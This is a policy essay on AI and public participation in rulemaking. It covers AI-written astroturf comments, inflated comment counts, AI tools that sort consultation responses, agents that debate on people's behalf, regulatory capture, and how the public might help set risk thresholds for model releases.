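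The Los Angeles Times, in an investigation reprinted by GovTech, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign. CleanTechnica (2026) reported that some comments carried the names of people who had not agreed to send them. It also reported allegations that another campaign against air regulators used residents' identities without consent. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). The Sierra Club wanted stricter rules on gas appliances, so it had an interest in discrediting the opposition.

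Nobody has shown that the emails decided the vote. Planning Magazine says they swayed it, while the Los Angeles Times says only that they may have. The vote was close enough that one or two members could have changed the result, but those members may have had other reasons to oppose the rules.

Public bodies are also receiving far more AI-written letters outside consultations. A senior Labour Party caseworker estimated that people had used AI for half the emails the party received, according to a Guardian report summarised by Kommersant (2026). Researchers call the problem "agentic flooding". Many of these letters presumably come from real people with real complaints, but each takes seconds to write and much longer to answer.

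### What a count of responses still tells officials

Writing a response used to take effort, so if 5,000 people each sent a letter, officials could infer that at least 5,000 people cared about the subject. Template responses weakened that inference, but officials could recognise the shared wording and group the letters together. A chatbot can give every letter different wording and a different anecdote, so a hundred letters from one organiser can look like the independent views of a hundred people.

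Technical detail seems to have helped comments succeed in the past, but it is becoming a weaker signal too. Anyone can now use AI to produce technical-sounding objections, including wrong ones, and a US agency may have to answer them if they seem significant. But AI also lets a small charity without a lawyer write the kind of comment agencies take seriously, so officials who discarded everything written with AI would lose the charity's comment as well as the fakes.

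US agencies have no legal duty to consider how many comments they receive (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*), but reporters and politicians cite the totals, which have been easy to inflate. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that anyone who attached a file to a comment on the federal website could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site would add that number to the total. In their test, one total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. News reports said a proposed rule on federal grants had received 500,000 comments, when the true figure was about 164,000. In September 2026, the government removed the form's question about how many people a comment represented.

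Officials may also be too quick to suspect fraud. The Critic rejects the suggestion that industry invented the 18,480 people who responded to an EU consultation on tobacco and vaping taxes. It argues that the taxes would affect tens of millions of people, and that a professional bot operation would have produced far more responses. A government that dislikes the answers has a reason to call them fake, so outsiders need to know how it decided which to exclude. Maani and Gilmore could not verify the health department's classification.

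Identity checks would make it harder to invent respondents or use real people's names without permission, though a real person could still submit a letter written entirely by AI. The checks would also stop some people from responding. An employee of an AI company may not want to criticise its safety practices under a verified name, and someone without secure immigration status may avoid any official form that asks for identification. Black, a councillor in Swansea, observes that online consultations already exclude people without computers.

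A less intrusive check is to contact a random sample of the people named on the comments. If 3 percent of the names were forged, a sample of 100 would include at least one forgery about 95 percent of the time. Officials would still need enough people to reply, and someone who invents a name can also create an email address and reply from it.

### How AI sorts responses into themes

The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help officials analyse them. The process has three main steps:

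1. A language model reads the answers to each question and proposes a list of themes. It merges similar themes and removes wording that takes a side, according to DSIT's *Consult*.
2. Officials edit and approve the list.
3. The model assigns one or more of the approved themes to each answer, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

Evaluators measured how closely the tool agreed with people using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

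F1 = 2 × themes both chose ÷ (themes the tool chose + themes the person chose)

If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to an answer and the tool assigns only A, the score is 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 0.67. Evaluators average the scores across all answers.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the Consult tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a larger test, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a consultation about disability benefits. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a similar tool and assessed it in the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

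| Test | Comparison | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Tool and reviewers who had seen its answers | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Tool and reviewers who had seen its answers | 0.816 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Two reviewers, both of whom had seen the tool's answers | 0.710 |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Tool and reviewers who had seen its answers | 0.93 |
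| Transport tool, blind test | Tool and people who had not seen its answers | 0.75 |

The Incubator for AI emphasises that Consult's answers matched the reviewers' answers more closely than the reviewers' answers matched each other. This comparison favours Consult because both reviewers started from its answers and changed what they disliked. If they make different changes, their answers will usually differ more from each other than from Consult's.

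The transport department's blind test avoids this problem. Its lower score suggests that people tend to accept what the tool shows them, although the two transport tests used different consultations, which may explain some of the gap. A score of 0.75 may still be about as good as a human analyst's, because on the questions where the department could make the comparison, the tool generally agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

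The department estimates that its tool cuts the time and cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation by 50 to 70 percent. Neither the department nor the Incubator found that accuracy differed meaningfully between the groups it checked, such as disabled and non-disabled respondents.

### Rare points

A consultation is supposed to find problems that officials have missed, and it takes only one person to point one out. Suppose 20,000 people comment on a deadline for reporting AI accidents. Most of the critics want more time, but one hospital engineer explains that staff would have to write the report while they were still restoring patients' records. An AI tool that groups comments by theme might file this under "concerns about the deadline" with 3,000 others. The theme would be accurate, but officials would miss the engineer's point unless someone read the comment.

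The evaluations provide little evidence about such cases. When the Incubator for AI checked whether the tool's errors changed the ranking of themes, it left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of answers. Reviewers marked 4.5 percent of answers, roughly 3,200, as raising a point outside the approved themes. The Incubator reasonably took this as a sign that the list contained all the common themes. But Consult could not choose "none of the above", so without human reviewers those answers would have gone unmarked.

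The Department for Transport tried to solve this by having its tool also look for "golden insights", rare points that could matter to policy. Officials reviewed the tool's suggestions and a random sample of responses, then made a final list of these insights. The tool had found 90 percent of them. This figure may be too high, because a rare point that the tool missed was unlikely to turn up in a random sample. In the blind test, the tool found 124 of the 165 main themes people had identified, and rare points are probably harder to find.

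Human analysts also miss things. They often build their list of themes from a sample, and the department's guidance recommends using 100 to 200 responses. The copyright consultation was unusually thorough because officials read every response. AI tools also process every response, so it may be best for them to count the common themes while people use the time saved to read unusual comments.

Sorting by theme does not solve the problem of fake comments, though. If a campaign sends 20,000 differently worded letters making the same argument, the tool may correctly assign them all to one theme, which then goes to the top of the list.

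### AI agents that debate for people

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago built and tested AI agents that each interview one person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. After each round, another AI system, the "Policy Writer", revises a shared proposal. Anthropic's 2023 experiment also used public input to shape AI, but its participants voted on statements and no agents debated for them.

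The researchers first had a language model play simulated people with invented life stories. In 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, these participants agreed so easily that every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity. The researchers therefore gave them a harder task, dividing a fixed budget among four priorities. For cybersecurity, for example, the priorities were AI defences, making companies pay for attacks that used their AI, certification, and tools for the public.

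The researchers measured how close the group's budget came to what each simulated person wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group chooses 25 percent for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

The main experiment covered 5,947 discussions, excluding 53 in which models refused to discuss biological research. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the other four models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

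In a further experiment with 6,000 discussions, all using Google's models, the budget of a participant's own group was on average 6.2 points closer to their wishes than the budgets of groups they had not joined. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points. If that held over the whole range tested, writing 100 words instead of 5 would add about 3.4 points, more than half the average benefit of taking part. People who knew how to instruct their agents could therefore gain an advantage unrelated to the merits of their views.

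### How people rated the agents

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans for an experiment whose hypotheses they had registered in advance. Each person tried three processes in random order:

- **Direct discussion.** The participant debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- **Agent representation.** An agent interviewed the participant and joined the debate in their place.
- **Single AI.** One AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget itself, also using four simulated interviews.

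Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a 10-point scale, participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, agent representation 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in fairness. On a satisfaction questionnaire, direct discussion scored 0.38 standard deviations above the single AI and agents scored 0.26 above it, which is 68 percent of 0.38. The fairness figure comes from a similar calculation with a gap of about 0.30, and the remaining difference between agents and direct discussion was too small to rule out chance.

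The satisfaction figure depends on the measure used. Agents closed only a little over half the gap on the 10-point comparison, and 40 percent on the ratings people gave during the process. All the gaps were fairly small to begin with.

Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt their agent had been "steamrolled". Eighty percent were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system. Participants changed their own budgets slightly more after direct discussion than after sending an agent (15.4 points versus 13.9), which suggests that using an agent may give people less reason to reconsider their views.

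The experiment could not show how agents compare with a citizens' panel, because the other participants in every discussion were AI. People split evenly when asked whether they would prefer agents or a discussion with other humans. The experiment also involved no real decision, and people may be less content with an agent when the outcome affects their job or safety.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that governments and companies cannot share with the public. For instance, an agent could see a company's safety tests before the company releases a new model. But the person it represented could not see the tests or judge how well the agent had argued, and the company might control both the evidence and the agents.

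### AI-Voyager

AI can also help people take part without speaking for them. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that lets people search 3,653 versions of laws, bills and other government documents, ask questions about them and draft changes. Each answer links to the passages it relies on. Users can also ask for an explanation from a particular viewpoint, such as a policymaker's or an AI developer's.

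On a test of 356 questions, AI-Voyager found an average of 83 percent of the relevant passages, compared with 80.5 percent for the best standard search method. On a fixed set of contracts and privacy policies, it found 99 percent. Finding the right law is evidently much of the difficulty, and a user who receives a well-sourced answer may not realise that another bill also applies. The test did not measure whether the answers were legally correct.

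Gaikwad and colleagues also asked 24 people aged 18 to 24 to use the site to study two AI bills that were new to them. When asked what they would change in the bills, most participants raised practical questions, such as who would enforce a rule or which industries it covered. Agencies often find such specific points useful. One participant asked what would happen to chatbot users' data after a 60-day retention period, because the bill did not require companies to delete it. The participant found this gap by following a question the AI suggested, so the tool can influence what people ask for as well as help them express it.

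Citations made participants trust the answers more, but participants rarely opened them. One praised the citations as a way to cross-check sources, then admitted, "I have not checked the sources here."

The study did not test the tools for editing bills and publishing proposals. Users can post drafts on the site for discussion, but the site has no formal channel to the legislatures.

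## Should frontier AI policy be opened to wider participation?

People who argue about opening up AI policy often mean different things by openness. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase in its title. The phrase can mean giving more people access to AI products, letting more people build and modify models, sharing the profits widely, or giving more people influence over how society governs AI.

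Wide participation in making AI rules can conflict with open access to AI models. An AI tool for discovering drugs is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but someone could also use it to find new poisons. If the public had a say, it might choose to restrict such a tool. A person can therefore consistently want the public to help make the rules and want tight limits on who may download a model.

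### The case for wider participation

The moral argument for wider participation is that frontier models could seriously harm people who never chose to use them, and nobody should impose a serious risk on others without giving them a say. Seger and colleagues add that competition may push AI companies into rash decisions. They cite BP, whose cost-cutting contributed to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

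The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replies in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) that people can have a say without participating directly. He considers broad participation redundant because it overlaps with institutions that already govern on citizens' behalf, and he would rather make those institutions more democratic. Some supporters of participation partly agree. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power to the People?* that participation exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics, in which decision-makers answer to citizens.

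Himmelreich's objection is convincing where a legislature has decided the question. But developers still largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and an election can't settle something that no elected body has taken up. Elections also leave out foreigners. Criminals could use an American model to attack a hospital in Kenya, whose patients can't vote in California. Seger and colleagues suggest panels drawn by lottery from the affected region or the whole world. Philosophers are still debating the issue, and in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) list eight sceptical arguments that they think look plausible but fail.

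Supporters also argue that outsiders know about harms that developers miss. *Power to the People?* describes how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. They then refused to share the recordings with companies because they feared that people with no connection to the language would shape its future. An engineer trying to improve speech recognition might not have seen that risk.

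That kind of knowledge is of little use in judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and Birhane and colleagues concede that the benefits of participation are hard to measure. But some local knowledge is relevant to frontier risks. Hospital staff, for example, know how long they can treat patients safely without computers, which a developer can't learn by testing its model.

Rules plausibly last longer when even their opponents accept that the process was fair, but the evidence for this is weaker. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that AI should not transform workplaces and public services without "a legitimate mandate". Australia's government dropped its proposed guardrails despite the large consultation behind them. Ireland's abortion reform has lasted, but voters had approved the constitutional change in a referendum, and no recommendation from an AI panel has had that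 backing.

### Do the experts depend on the companies?

Leaving policy to experts is risky if most of them work for AI companies, take money from them or hope to join them. A government that consults only these experts may hear the same views it already hears from the companies.

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues investigated how companies influence policy in the United States. They held 17 online interviews with AI policy specialists in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staffers, five with researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

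| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards certain problems and solutions, such as voluntary safety plans | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby at private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers, or supply the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about models and publicise favourable examples | 9 |
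| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsor articles and events, or cultivate journalists | 7 |

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence. Most interviewees did not think US policy had been captured. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would protect large companies from new competitors.

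The sample was small and not random, and people are more likely to mention something if an interviewer has just shown it to them. The counts measure how many interviewees thought a channel important, but not how often it changed a policy. Interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might disagree about which policies count as captured.

It is hard to find specialists who have never depended on the AI industry. One interviewee recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an academic conference whether they had ever had ties to Google DeepMind, and a large share had. *Power to the People?* is itself an example, since six of its seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind and Birhane did the work during an internship at DeepMind. These ties don't make the paper's arguments wrong, and many of those arguments are unwelcome to companies.

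Birhane has since led a much harsher study with a different team, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). The team searched 100 news articles for 27 "mechanisms of capture" and found 249 instances. They call the problem an emergency but say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list of mechanisms is very broad and includes hyping technology and disregarding existing laws, which companies can do without influencing a regulator.

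The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles that came from the researchers' own discussions, but in 3 percent of the 75 they drew from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but it can't show whether companies control AI policy.

Public comments give some reason to think that governments could get evidence from groups other than businesses. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* found that universities and civil society groups cite more evidence than businesses. Individuals cite the least, with 38 percent fewer sources than businesses in comments of equal length. Opening a comment round to everyone may therefore add less documented evidence than making sure universities and civil society groups can take part, though individuals can describe their own experience, which needs no citation.

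Wider participation can also bring in more lobbies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because so many groups would try to influence it. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may all want to protect their work from AI. They have a right to be heard, but their interests are not the same as the public's either. A regulator that heard from several lobbies instead of one would still need to find out what people without a lobby wanted.

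### Technical, secret and urgent decisions

Most members of the public can't judge whether a safety test is sound, but neither can most ministers, who rely on advisers. A citizens' panel can question experts in the same way, although Birhane and colleagues warn that learning enough to take part is a burden.

Companies can also benefit from making a political question look technical. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than their opponents. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Another interviewee said this approach sidelines groups that have a stake in the policy but no engineers.

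Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. If a company published exactly how a model helped its testers plan a biological attack, it could help a real attacker. Companies also have legitimate trade secrets. These are reasons to withhold the method, but rarely to withhold the fact that the model failed a test or the limit the company applied. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies also withheld information about their training data and how they collected it, which is much harder to defend on safety grounds.

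In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in two rounds in 2024. In the first round, 81 percent thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Most considered new forms of citizen participation desirable, but thought them less likely to happen and ranked participation last among their priorities. One respondent said that democratic decisions are slow because governments must consult every group in society. Another replied that regulation sets out the values new technology must respect, so it need not keep up with each invention.

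The survey reflects a narrow group. The researchers invited 203 people, and no more than two industry respondents took part in either round. It does not show that participation is the main cause of delay. The experts put most weight on giving regulators enough resources to enforce the law.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush expose the public to regulatory capture, because they know little about AI and get their expertise from the dominant companies. The paper uses this to argue against hasty regulation, but the argument applies equally to fast rulemaking behind closed doors.

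A government could also consult more often on some questions than on others. Tests may need frequent changes as models improve, while the amount of risk that people will accept probably changes more slowly. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments set the goals and licensed private regulators compete to supply methods for meeting them. Officials might then oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But the regulators would sell their services to the companies they check, and the paper acknowledges that the two could collude.

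### A threshold for halting a release

Seger and colleagues treat how much risk is acceptable as a hard question of value, which people will answer differently depending on their culture and circumstances. What a safety test shows, by contrast, is a question of fact. This distinction can help to some extent in deciding who should take part.

Suppose a government proposes that a developer must halt a model's release if the model would add more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a cyber attack that closes a region's hospitals for a day. A rough estimate would be:

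added risk = serious attempts per year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

Experts think each attempt now has a 0.10 percent chance of success, which would rise to 0.12 percent with the model. If they expect four attempts a year, the added risk is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 percent, or 0.8 in 1,000, and the developer may release the model. If they expect 15 attempts, the added risk is 0.30 percent, or 3 in 1,000, and the developer must stop.

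| Part of the decision | Who could inform it | What they could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The limit of 1 in 1,000 | Members of the public, chosen by lottery | How much risk they would accept for the model's benefits |
| The harm: hospitals closed for a day | Patients, nurses and hospital engineers | Which services fail first, and whether people die well before a day has passed |
| The chances of success | Independent security researchers with access to the model | Whether the tests resemble a real attack |
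| The model's abilities and safeguards | The developer | Test results, known weaknesses and the cost of delay |
| The number of attempts | Intelligence agencies and hospital security staff | Attacks that nobody has made public |

When the evidence is uncertain, it doesn't work to have the public decide the limit and experts estimate the risk. If there could be anywhere from two to 15 attempts a year, someone has to choose whether to act on the best guess or the worst case, and testing can't settle that choice.

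The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence we need before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An expert who reports that a model is "below the limit" has therefore decided how much doubt other people should accept, unless someone else has set a rule for doubtful cases.

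Choosing what to measure also involves values. A limit on hospital closures would not cover a model that helps criminals rob thousands of pensioners. People also need facts to decide how much risk to accept. A panel might accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 if it learned that the model would also help hospitals find their own security flaws, but reject it if a safer model was six months away. Much of that information would come from the developer, so independent experts would have to check it before the panel relied on it.

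The public should therefore help set the limit and the rule for doubtful cases, ideally before any particular model is waiting for release, when there is less pressure to fit the rule to a finished product. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) similarly argues that people should help establish how developers will answer for their systems before anyone builds them. Experts could then apply the rule quickly, and in private where necessary. A legislature should still adopt the rule, because a panel chosen by lottery has no authority to stop a company from selling a product.

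Even this arrangement may leave too little room for politics. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, which summarises a paper written with the political scientist Hahrie Han, criticises many people in AI for wanting democracy without politics. A nurses' union might reject the panel's limit, campaign against it and support candidates who promise a stricter one. That would slow policymaking, but this pressure may also make ministers keep a rule after companies object.

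### Remedies for unequal resources

Unions and charities can apply such pressure only if they have staff and money. Himmelreich objects that participation takes so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. Birhane and colleagues favour participation but observe that invitations typically miss the worst-off, including people who read poorly or have no time to spare. A company with a policy department can easily attend an extra workshop, but a small charity may be unable to. This is a good reason not to add meetings without funding participation.

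California's utilities regulator has long had a scheme that reimburses consumer groups for the cost of taking part in its cases. Groups can claim if the regulator finds that they made a substantial contribution, which means that it adopted at least some of their arguments or recommendations. These findings are fairly good evidence that funded groups influence decisions, although the regulator is judging its own openness and might have reached some of the same conclusions alone. Customers ultimately fund the scheme through their bills, and groups must cover their own costs until they are reimbursed. An AI regulator could run a similar scheme but charge developers for it and pay small groups in advance.

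Published meeting records can reveal an imbalance, but there is less evidence that they correct it. Industry accounted for 77 percent of senior European Commission members' meetings on AI in 2023, according to a count based on the EU's register that Wei and colleagues cite. One of their interviewees expected disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly, and most doubted that transparency would be enough.

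Birhane and colleagues (2026) call for binding rules on contact between governments and AI companies, drawing on campaigns against the tobacco industry. The comparison is limited because health officials can write smoking laws with little help from cigarette makers, while AI officials need developers' test results and access to their models.

The best precedent for using security-cleared representatives comes from the US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, which usually hears only the government's side. Under a 2015 law, it appoints outside lawyers, normally with security clearance, in cases that raise new or significant legal questions. In 2018 some of these lawyers argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were too lax. The court agreed on the main points, an appeals court upheld its ruling on record-keeping, and the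 FBI had to change its rules.

An AI regulator could similarly let experts chosen by unions or charities see a developer's confidential tests. The experts could not tell members of those organizations what they had seen, so the members would have to trust them. In the surveillance case, a judge had to rule on the lawyers' arguments. Unless the regulator had a duty to reply, it could listen to the experts and do nothing.
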